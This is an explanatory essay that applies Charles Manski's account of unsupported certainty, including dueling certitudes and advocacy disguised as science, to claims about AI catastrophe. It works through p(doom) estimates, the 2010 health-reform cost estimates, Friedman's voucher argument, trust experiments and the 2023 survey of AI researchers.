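# Conflating science with advocacy in claims about AI risk

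## Manski's account of unsupported certainty

The economist Charles Manski says that analysts conflate science with advocacy when they choose assumptions because they lead to a conclusion fixed in advance, and then present the result as a finding. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, describes this as one of six related practices by which public policy studies express more certainty than their evidence supports. The public argument over whether AI could cause a catastrophe is an obvious place to look for the same practices, because people on every side sound very sure even though there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count.

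Even among people who work in AI, estimates vary widely for p(doom), an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collected some of these figures in March 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had mentioned probabilities of about 10 to 25% in interviews, while the figure for the AI researcher Yann LeCun was below 0.01%. The lowest of the executives' figures is at least a thousand times LeCun's.

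Many texts for the general public state an answer without giving a probability. El Louadi, a critic of such texts, writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that two publications of that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.) On the reassuring side, *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out the investor Marc Andreessen's reasoning in steps, ending with the claim that such fears are "unfounded speculation rather than legitimate scientific concern". An essay in Noema calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario that depends on dubious assumptions". A related fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop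 an AI system. The open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments used the phrase when it asked whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*).

These authors cannot all be right. Readers can use Manski's account to help judge who has claimed more than the evidence allows, even though it does not show who is right. They can make that judgment without knowing how the future turns out.

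### Assumptions, data and conclusions

Manski reduces empirical research to one line:

assumptions + data → conclusions

Data alone never yield a prediction. Even the forecast that next year will resemble this one assumes that nothing relevant will change. Checking a prediction therefore means checking both its logic, which is whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions and the data, and its credibility, which is whether anyone has good reason to believe the assumptions. Competent analysts should agree about the logic, but credibility is subjective in Manski's account, and they can disagree about it indefinitely.

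Checking an argument's logic is separate from checking whether its assumptions are credible. Suppose that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. It follows that AI will destroy humanity, but the argument gives no reason to believe either assumption. Similarly, if engineers will repair every dangerous fault in time, then no fault will do serious damage, but this argument gives no reason to believe that engineers will do so. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for certainty expressed without credible assumptions and data behind it, with "incredible" in its literal sense of "not believable".

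With the same data, stronger assumptions yield stronger conclusions, and strong enough assumptions yield certainty. But the stronger the assumptions behind an inference, the less reason there is to believe it, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Elementary probability shows why. If an argument needs three independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A fourth assumption can only lower that chance. If one assumption fails, the argument fails, though its conclusion may still be true for some other reason. The law applies to firm predictions of disaster and of safety alike, since both need strong assumptions. It can clearly rank two arguments only when one assumes everything the other does and something more.

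Some assumptions are also non-refutable, meaning that the available data cannot contradict them. Disputes can persist because people can hold opposite assumptions that are all consistent with the evidence. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, gives the example of American state laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Some studies found that these laws cut every category of violent crime by 5 to 8 percent, while others, using similar data, found little effect or an increase. No data can show how much crime a state with such a law would have had without it, so each team had to assume that number, and dozens of studies have not settled the matter.

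A claim about how a superintelligence would treat people is in the same position as long as there is no superintelligence to observe. Experiments on existing models bear on the claim only if we assume that their results carry over. Manski describes the attitude of an analyst who holds on to such an assumption as "I will maintain this assumption until it is proved wrong", and he concedes that logic does not forbid it. But an opponent can adopt the opposite assumption on the same terms, and then no data can ever resolve their disagreement.

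When most analysts find an assumption credible, they may speak of a scientific consensus, and some go on to call the assumption a fact, which Manski regards as overreach. Consensus on a non-refutable assumption shows only what experts find believable. It may be the best guide a layperson has, but it adds no observations to those the experts already had.

### The six practices

Manski sorts the ways of producing incredible certitude into six practices.

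- Conventional certitude: a prediction that people generally accept as true, although it may not be. His main example is the official cost estimate for a bill before the US Congress.
- Dueling certitudes: contradictory predictions, each stated as certain, that rest on different assumptions. In the 1990s analysts at the RAND Corporation estimated that cutting US cocaine use by one percent would cost $34 million through treatment and $783 million through action in the source countries. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses replied that intercepting the drug near its source would do it for a few tens of millions a year. A committee that Manski chaired found that neither study was a sound basis for policy.
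- Conflating science and advocacy: choosing assumptions because they yield a conclusion fixed in advance, and presenting the result as research. Manski's case is Milton Friedman's argument for school vouchers. The National Academies' *Communicating Uncertainty*, which reports a talk by Manski, gives "model shopping" as another, where advocates go looking for a model that supports their view.
- Wishful extrapolation: using untenable assumptions to carry a finding over to a situation that nobody studied. A drug trial may enroll volunteers, last two or three years and measure cholesterol, when doctors want to know about heart attacks over a lifetime in patients who never volunteered for anything.
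- Illogical certitude: drawing a conclusion that does not follow. A common case is the researcher whose statistical test fails to reject a hypothesis and who then reports the hypothesis as proved.
- Media overreach: premature or exaggerated public reporting of research, as when a newspaper put the dollar value of a good kindergarten teacher on its front page on the strength of some conference slides.

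Only illogical certitude necessarily involves a mistake in reasoning. A study can involve wishful extrapolation or conflate science with advocacy even if every step is valid, so a reader who checks only the derivation will miss the problem. Manski's complaint was that researchers assume more than their data support, not that they lie. "It's not that they're fraudulent," he said in the talk that the National Academies reported.

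Manski has continued to use the account. *Incredible Certitude* (2025) draws on official statistics, criminal justice and medicine, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates the typology. Searches found no work that applies the account to claims about AI risk, so that application is this reference's own.

Analysts of superintelligence have nothing comparable to the decades of spending records available to analysts of a health law. Any confident claim that AI will or will not cause a catastrophe must therefore rely more on assumptions.

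### The health reform estimates of 2010

Manski's best-known example concerns the health reform that became the Affordable Care Act. The Congressional Budget Office (2010), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, wrote to the Speaker of the House on 18 March 2010, shortly before the vote, that the legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over the years 2010 to 2019. Three days later Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, wrote in the *New York Times* that it would increase them by $562 billion. Manski quotes both figures as a case of dueling certitudes. The estimates differ by $700 billion and in the direction of the change, and neither came with a range.

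Manski slightly overstates his case when he writes that the office's letter expressed no uncertainty. Its director, Douglas Elmendorf, called the estimate preliminary and noted that it left out spending that later Congresses would have to approve year by year. In *The Effects Of Health Reform on the Federal Budget*, presented at a conference that April, Elmendorf (2010) said that estimates for comprehensive reforms were "extremely uncertain". But the ten-year figure, by then $143 billion, was still a single number.

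The $700 billion does not come from an arithmetic error, and Holtz-Eakin did not accuse his old office of making one. The clearest evidence is a second letter, which the Congressional Budget Office (2010) sent on 19 March to Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman who had asked how the estimate would change under different terms. Two of the answers reversed the estimate's sign.

| What the estimate counts | Effect on deficits, 2010–2019 | Source of the figure |
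|---|---|---|
| The health legislation as written | $138 billion lower | Congressional Budget Office |
| The same, plus a separate bill raising Medicare's payments to doctors | $59 billion higher | Congressional Budget Office |
| The legislation as written, without the cash flows of Medicare's hospital trust fund | $260 billion higher | Congressional Budget Office |
| The legislation on Holtz-Eakin's assumptions | $562 billion higher | Manski, quoting Holtz-Eakin |

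The doctors' bill would have cost $208 billion by itself, or about $10 billion less if the bills took effect together. Subtracting the $138 billion saving from that lower cost gives the $59 billion in the table, allowing for rounding. The legislation would have improved the trust fund's finances by $398 billion, and subtracting the same $138 billion from that gives $260 billion. One office produced all three figures within two days from the same projections.

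Part of the quarrel was about what future Congresses would do. The budget office has to score a law as written, so it counted the law's planned cuts in Medicare payments as real savings. Holtz-Eakin (2011), in *Health Reform*, his testimony to a Senate committee, doubted that Medicare could absorb those cuts. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that defended the law, reported in *Health Reform Will Reduce the Deficit* that Congress had let virtually all the Medicare savings in the budget laws of 1990, 1993 and 2005 take effect, along with nearly four-fifths of those in the 1997 law. Critics pointed to the formula for doctors' pay, whose cuts Congress kept blocking. Both sides were extrapolating from the same history, and nobody in 2010 could observe what Congress would do in 2017. Marron, in *The Budget Uncertainties of Health Reform*, suspected that political uncertainty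 of this kind divided optimists from pessimists more than technical questions such as how employers and insurers would respond to the law.

The rest of the dispute was about what to count, which even a perfect forecast would not have settled. Holtz-Eakin objected that the same Medicare savings could not both extend the life of the trust fund and pay for new insurance coverage. CBPP answered that this was normal accounting, and that the cost of higher doctors' pay would exist with or without the reform. Reason's *Deficit-Reduction Doubts* reports a later article in which Holtz-Eakin and Michael Ramlet listed $274.6 billion in spending that the official score had left out, including $209.6 billion for doctors' pay. Whether that pay belongs in the total depends on what the total is meant to measure. Arguments over p(doom) can mix the same two kinds of disagreement, since people may differ both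 over what AI will do and over which outcomes count as doom, and by what date.

### Intervals in place of single numbers

Manski's remedy is to replace the single number with an interval estimate, a range of values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Manski explains the idea with official statistics, where some people always fail to answer the survey. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 people answer a survey, and 45 of those 900 are out of work. With no assumption about the 100 who did not reply, the number out of work lies between 45 (if all of them have jobs) and 145 (if none do), so the rate is between 4.5% and 14.5%. If one assumes that the 100 nonrespondents resemble everybody else, the rate is exactly 5%, but the added precision comes entirely from an assumption that the survey cannot test. A weaker assumption, that nonrespondents are between one and three times as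 likely as respondents to be out of work, gives a range of 5% to 6%.

Manski prefers ranges partly because he thinks being candid about uncertainty is part of science. He also has practical reasons. People who disagree about strong assumptions can often agree on weak ones, and a policy maker who thinks the answer is already known will see no point in paying for more research or in hedging. For bills before Congress, Manski suggests that the Congressional Budget Office publish a low score and a high score. The office came close to doing this in its letter to Ryan. It expected the law as written to lower deficits in the decade after 2019 by around half a percent of national output. If Congress dropped or softened certain provisions and raised doctors' pay, it expected deficits to rise by around a quarter of a percent of output. Readers can see from the two figures that whether deficits rise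 or fall depends on what Congress does next.

Manski questions the usual objection to reporting ranges, which is that nobody wants them. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told him at a conference in 1988 that "the client needs a point," and President Lyndon Johnson is supposed to have told an economist that ranges are for cattle. Manski doubts that policy makers are so much worse at handling uncertainty than ordinary people, most of whom give sensible probabilities when an interviewer asks for them. British government departments already have to state upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws. He takes more seriously the objection that Congress is a group of people with conflicting aims, and that better information does not always lead such a group to better decisions. He also admits that available data cannot refute the view that policy makers are better off with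 false certainty.

Manski argues that even a probability, which is itself an expression of uncertainty, can be stated with more certainty than the evidence supports. His example is an online tool from the US National Cancer Institute that takes eight facts about a woman and her family and returns a precise probability that she will develop breast cancer. The research article behind the tool gives margins of error for two illustrative women, and one is much wider than the other. The tool omits these margins, so a doctor who reads off 1.7% cannot tell whether the evidence supports that figure or only a broad range around it. A p(doom) of 10% has the same defect if the person who gives it cannot explain why it is not 2% or 40%.

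Collecting many such numbers does not produce an interval estimate either. Manski quotes a warning that the government's health actuaries published with their estimates for the 2010 reform, which said that the actual costs might fall outside the range of everyone's estimates. The p(doom) figures of Altman, Amodei, Musk and LeCun range from under 0.01% to about 25%. They also rest on different and mostly unstated assumptions, and the right answer may lie outside that range.

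## How advocacy reverses the direction of inference

In Manski's formula, inference runs from assumptions and data to conclusions. A researcher who follows it picks assumptions for reasons unrelated to where they lead, works out what they and the data imply, and reports the result even if it is unwelcome. An advocate starts with the conclusion, looks for assumptions that would yield it, and drops those that would not. The advocate then writes up the argument in the usual order, with the assumptions first and the conclusion last.

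Readers may not be able to tell from the finished text that the author started with the conclusion, because the assumptions imply it whichever came first. Working backward can be legitimate, and mathematicians often guess a theorem and then look for assumptions that prove it. It does harm when the author doesn't tell readers that equally believable assumptions led to a different conclusion.

Manski and Daniel Nagin studied whether young offenders in Utah were more likely to reoffend if they were confined in residential facilities than if they were treated outside them. The records show what each offender did after the sentence actually given, but not what the same person would have done after the other one, so the answer depended on assumptions about how judges choose sentences. If judges choose whichever sentence makes reoffending least likely, the data suggest that mandatory confinement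 would increase crime. If judges instead confine only the offenders they consider high-risk, the same data suggest that it would reduce crime. Manski and Nagin published both results, but an advocate for either policy could have published only the favorable one without making an error.

Estimates of AI risk can leave even more room to work backward from a conclusion. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three steps, and that the evidence is so thin that an author could defend any probability from 20% to 80% for each step, given the steps before it. Using 20% for every step makes the probability of catastrophe 0.8%, and using 80% makes it 51%. An author who has already settled on "less than one percent" or "more likely than not" can therefore reach that conclusion with inputs that are each defensible.

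### Friedman's case for school vouchers

Manski's main example is the economist Milton Friedman, whose 1955 essay revived the idea that government should stop running free public schools and give parents vouchers to spend at any school that meets set standards. Friedman began by assuming a society that takes the freedom of the individual, or of the family, as its ultimate objective and relies mainly on voluntary exchange. He allowed three grounds for government to step in: monopolies and similar market failures, "neighborhood effects" (harms or benefits to other people for which compensation is impractical), and paternalistic concern for children. He concluded that these grounds might justify paying for vouchers but not running the schools, which he called "nationalization" of the education industry.

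Whether Friedman was right depends heavily on how large the neighborhood effects are, and he knew the main candidates. Public schools might teach the common values that a stable society needs. Private schools might let parents of one class group together, so that children from different backgrounds no longer mix. Friedman granted that the argument from common values had "considerable force" but thought it "by no means clear" that it was valid. On class divisions, he wrote that it was "not at all clear that the stated results would follow." He cited no evidence on either effect and did not ask anyone to collect any.

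Taken literally, "by no means clear" was accurate. According to Manski, almost nobody knew anything about the size of these effects in the mid-1950s, and much of that knowledge was still missing in 2011. The trouble is that Friedman counted the ignorance against public schools only. In steps, his argument runs like this:

1. Families should buy schooling in a free market unless someone shows a good reason for government to run the schools.
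2. Nobody has shown that private schools would erode common values or divide the classes.
3. So government should not run the schools.

A defender of public schools can copy it exactly:

1. Government should go on running the schools unless someone shows that replacing them would do no harm.
2. Nobody has shown that private schools would leave common values and the mixing of classes intact.
3. So government should go on running the schools.

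In 1955 the second line was true in both versions. The conclusions differ because the first lines differ about which side loses when there is no evidence. Manski calls Friedman's reasoning the rhetoric of advocacy, and he expects that a defender who reversed it would only produce dueling certitudes. In his view, a scientific analysis would have included the admission that economic theory alone cannot determine how to organize schools, because the answer depends on effects nobody had measured.

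Friedman did state his assumption about freedom, so a reader who rejects it knows where they disagree with him. But his argument depends just as much on a factual assumption he did not state, that the harmful neighborhood effects are too small to matter. Evidence could have tested that assumption. People who write about AI do the same thing when they infer disaster from "nobody has shown that we could control a superintelligence," or safety from "nobody has shown that it would be dangerous."

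### Signs that a reader can look for

The voucher essay suggests checking whether an author places the burden of proof on only one side. When an author writes "there is no evidence that", it is worth checking whether the same could be said of the author's own position. But a one-sided burden can be legitimate. When a decision cannot wait, someone has to lose by default, and criminal courts have a good reason for making it the prosecution. The burden is suspicious when the author assigns it without giving a reason.

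Predictability is another sign. Manski remarks that certain think tanks seem almost always to reach strong liberal or strong conservative conclusions, and that some academics are just as predictable. If readers can guess a report's conclusion from who published it, the data may have had little influence on it. But the analyst may also have formed that view from data years earlier. People tend to join organizations that share their views, and a researcher who has concluded after long study that AI is dangerous will probably look for a job with people who agree. Manski allows that predictable analysts may have started without preconceptions.

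In the late 1980s Scott Lilly, a senior congressional staffer, told Manski that he found it prudent to treat all policy analysis as advocacy. He preferred studies from think tanks known for advocacy to studies from supposedly neutral academics. He knew which way the think tanks leaned and could still learn from them, but he found it hard to learn from academics who might be hiding their biases. His rule makes sense for a busy reader, but a reader who knows which way an author leans still doesn't know how far, and one who treats everything as advocacy will also discount the study that got it right.

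A missing range is weaker evidence of advocacy than it seems, because authors often leave ranges out from habit or on instruction. The Congressional Budget Office gave Congress a single figure for the 2010 health reform because that was its established practice, and Manski praises the office for its impartiality. Few research papers in any field say what evidence would change the author's mind, so an author who leaves this out isn't necessarily dogmatic. Advocates can also fake both a range and a statement of this kind. Someone who knows that readers look for a range can choose its two ends to suit a conclusion, just as they could choose a single number.

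None of these signs shows why an author chose an assumption, but people still guess at motives. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, criticizes an editorial in *Nature* that suggested the specter of an all-powerful AI "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It may well have that effect, but the risk could still be real, and the scientists who warn of it could still be sincere.

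A reader can judge the practice without knowing the author's motive. The reader can find the assumption the conclusion depends on, replace it with another that fits the data equally well, and see whether the conclusion still holds. If it does not, the author should give a reason for preferring the original assumption. Without one, the paper's claim goes beyond its evidence.

### Why authors choose certainty

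Many authors who are not advocates also leave out uncertainty. Manski blames incentives. Scientists reward colleagues for strong, novel findings, and the public, impatient for solutions, rewards simple analyses that end in a clear recommendation. Many economic consultants share Hausman's view that the client needs a single number. Manski also cites the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who observed in 1963 that government statistical offices defend their figures partly because Congress might cut their funding if it began to doubt them.

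Some authors have a philosophical reason. In a different essay, from 1953, Friedman advised scientists to pick one hypothesis from those that fit the evidence equally well, using criteria such as simplicity, even though the choice "must to some extent be arbitrary". Manski objects that Friedman never explained why a scientist should pick only one instead of reporting what each predicts. As far as Manski knows, no one has shown that favoring the simplest hypothesis leads to better policy.

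In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski sets aside private motives such as career and advocacy, which may explain false certainty but don't make it good for society. He then examines three ways it might benefit the public.

The most common claim is that people cannot cope with uncertainty. Clinical psychologists recognize extreme intolerance of uncertainty as part of generalized anxiety disorder, but surveys find that only about 3 to 7% of people ever have that disorder. Psychologists have also found that uncertainty can make pleasant events more pleasant and unpleasant ones worse. People in experiments are often overconfident, but they rarely answer 0 or 100% when asked for a probability. Manski concludes that people vary a great deal and that little evidence supports the claim.

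It is also possible that false certainty saves effort. A person can pick one possible state of the world, pretend that it is the true one, and choose the best action for it. Manski works out when this shortcut is safe. Score every outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), let *α* be the probability that the chosen state is the true one, and let *g* be the gap in score, in that state, between the best action and the runner-up. Then a full analysis of the uncertainty can improve on the shortcut by at most

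(1 − *α*) − *αg*

If this is zero or less, the full analysis is a waste of time. With a gap *g* of 0.4, that happens once *α* exceeds about 71%. But if the worst outcome is a catastrophe, ordinary differences between policies cover only a small part of the scale. If *g* is 0.01, the shortcut is guaranteed to be safe only when *α* is above 99%. So an official who plans as if AI will certainly turn out fine needs to be almost certain of it already, and the convenience of the shortcut is no evidence that it will.

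The remaining argument is that people who agree to treat one number as true can avoid some quarrels and act together. Manski accepts this for accounting. The United States needs a single population figure for each state to divide the seats in the House of Representatives, although the census contains errors. But an agency can publish a figure for official use and still describe how uncertain it is. In the published version of the paper, Manski allows that incredible certitude may have some appeal in limited contexts and concludes that "it should not be a general practice."

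### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Authors who fear for their credibility are predicting how readers will react, and psychologists have tested that prediction. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of reporting the same figure in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. The 1,122 participants in the first experiment read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single number. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" unemployed people, or a sentence saying that the number was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

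| What participants read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number with a vague statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the vague statement produced a statistically significant loss of trust. When the researchers pooled the four online experiments, they found that ranges also slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.55 for vague statements. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a real news story saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the others did.

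People may react differently to uncertainty about a forecast than to uncertainty about a fact that could in principle have been counted, such as unemployment in August. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both kinds of number during the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a second study, some of the 2,309 British participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not measurably reduce trust in the forecast or in the people who made it. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which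 people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number.

Later reviews have mostly found small effects or none. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies showed no effect. They also found weaknesses in the field, such as the use of made-up situations with no real communicator in most studies.

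Gustafson and Rice reported in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020) that numerical ranges had positive or neutral effects in the studies they covered, while news of expert disagreement never had positive ones. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, which covered 43 articles, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, whereas reporting disagreement had a small negative effect. A candid account of AI risk has to report a lot of disagreement, and its ranges would be much wider than 3.7% to 4.1%. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) note in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* that audiences may receive narrow ranges better than wide ones. Assuming that results about unemployment figures carry over to forecasts of human extinction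 would itself be wishful. Still, the evidence counts against the general claim that the public punishes every admission of uncertainty.

An author may want readers' support as well as their trust. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, gave British participants either a persuasive text or a balanced one that included drawbacks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. On COVID-19 vaccines, the two groups trusted their texts about equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. On nuclear power, the group that read the persuasive text rated it less trustworthy but supported nuclear power more strongly. An advocate who cares about support more than trust could reasonably conclude from this that one-sided writing works.

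Confident messaging may work less well over time. In a randomized trial on vaccine announcements, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found that confident messages could bring benefits at first. When participants then learned that the vaccine was less effective than announced, trust in the government's representative generally fell, but it fell less among those who had heard about the uncertainty from the start. However, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that admitting the evidence is uncertain loses an author more trust the better that evidence fits what readers already believe. If so, both campaign groups and AI companies have a reason to sound most certain when addressing their own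 supporters.

### Stakes and standards of proof

Manski's account assumes that a researcher can keep a preferred outcome out of the choice of assumptions. Some philosophers nevertheless think that values belong in science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require much better evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Heather Douglas makes a similar point in a passage that Price quotes. Emergency rooms put up with many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas sees no reason to hold scientists to a lower standard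 than everyone else in considering the consequences of their errors.

This is a good argument about when to act. If a patient with chest pain has a 2% chance of a heart attack, the doctor is right to keep the patient in for tests, but would be wrong to tell the family that a heart attack is 90% likely. Douglas herself makes a similar distinction, saying that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace it.

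Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that settling on a probability of, say, 10% already means accepting the hypothesis that 10% is correct. He had a point, though an interval estimate weakens it. An author who reports that the evidence allows anything from 1% to 40% still has to decide where the range ends, but does not have to claim that 10% is correct.

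Price applies the argument from stakes to AI. The worse a possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so a warning of catastrophe needs less proof than a dismissal. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, but engineers later told Richard Feynman that they put it at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests the safety of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He faults the editors of *Nature* for dismissing "fearmongering narratives" without anything like the expertise that such confidence would require, though he takes no side on whether the warnings are correct.

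Unlike Friedman, Price gives a reason for placing the burden of proof where he does, and simple arithmetic supports it. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*L*. A huge loss makes *C*/*L* tiny, so a small *p* is enough. But the size of the loss does not change *p*, so an author who states a higher probability because so much is at stake has counted the stakes twice, once in *L* and again in *p*.

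Price's limit of one in 10 million also makes exaggeration unnecessary. Even a risk of 0.01%, the upper limit of Yann LeCun's p(doom), would be a thousand times higher, so LeCun would have to defend a far lower figure before Price's argument justified ignoring the danger. A campaigner gains nothing by saying 90% instead of 1%, because both figures are far above the limit. Campaigners can even argue for caution without giving a probability. Minimax regret, a method Manski discusses, picks the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. If a precaution means a loss of 1 and would fully prevent a loss of 100, the method favors taking it, because taking it needlessly means a regret of 1 and wrongly skipping it means a regret of 99.

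The difference between a low and a high probability starts to matter when the precaution is expensive. Funding research or setting up a regulator costs little compared with the possible loss. Halting AI development for years would be far more expensive, and could also lead to deaths if it delayed medical advances. *C*/*L* might then fall between 1% and 50%, so the choice between those two probabilities would decide the question. People who think that delay is the greater danger can even reverse the burden of proof, as the investor Marc Andreessen does. Advocates have the most to gain from a high or low estimate when the precaution is this expensive, and readers most need one made without regard to the stakes.

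Price's answer to the objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging has the same weakness. The objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone who invents a large enough disaster can demand almost any precaution. Price replies that any practical response has to rely on the experts who raise the alarm, and that for AI the probabilities they claim are "very far from tiny". That reply works only if those probabilities reflect evidence. If the experts raised them because the stakes are high, the objection is as strong as before.

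## Risk numbers that come from asking people

Most of the expert probabilities that Price relies on come from asking people for a number. In Manski's formula, the data are these answers, which are direct evidence only of what people believe. To get from "researchers say 5%" to "the risk is about 5%", a reader has to assume that researchers' beliefs track the risk. Nobody can test that assumption directly for an event that has never happened. Each way of asking also requires its own assumptions, some of which a reader can check.

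### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a much-quoted survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. The team offered respondents $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part.

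A random draw decided which of three questions about extinction each respondent saw.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first question, with "within the next 100 years" added | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

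The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so a quarter of respondents must have said 19% or more. An author can accurately quote either the median or the mean, depending on whether they want a small number or a large one.

Any catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the event in the second row cannot be more probable than the one in the first. Yet its median was twice as high, and the same thing happened in the 2022 survey. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were drawn at random, so they are comparable. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture.

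Nearly all respondents also answered a question that told them to assume machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes. "Extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean is lower than in the table, even though taking the technology for granted might be expected to raise it. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the highest answers.

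Other changes of wording have had much larger effects. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million. The much lower estimates came from people who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

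Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that this undermines the 5%. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These are fair reasons to accept the median as a report of what researchers believe, but Grace also says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

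### Who answered, and who did not

Manski's treatment of missing answers applies to a survey with a 15% response rate in which 38% of respondents gave extremely bad long-run outcomes at least a 10% chance. With no assumption about the 85% who did not reply, the share of all contacted researchers who would have said the same is between 6% (if no nonrespondents would) and 91% (if all of them would). If the share among nonrespondents is between half and one and a half times the share among respondents, the range is 22% to 54%. Anyone who quotes 38% for the whole field is assuming that the share is the same in both groups.

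Grace has some evidence that respondents don't differ much from the researchers who didn't respond. Respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, and their median answer was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. So it seems unlikely that the median was 5% because worried researchers responded in large numbers. The mean is easier to skew, because a few dozen extra people answering 90% can move it.

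Critics have objected to the questions as well as the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many assumed an "existential-risk perspective". Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organizations tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it because the questions did not say how people would die out. Given the second row of the table, naming a mechanism would not necessarily have lowered the answers. I think Dietterich's best point is that he doubts most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and nobody asked them to back up their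 numbers.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". Newer surveys have mostly used different respondents or different questions. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same question as the one in the first row, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their mean answer before the event as 50.5%. That audience represents only people who attend such events. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

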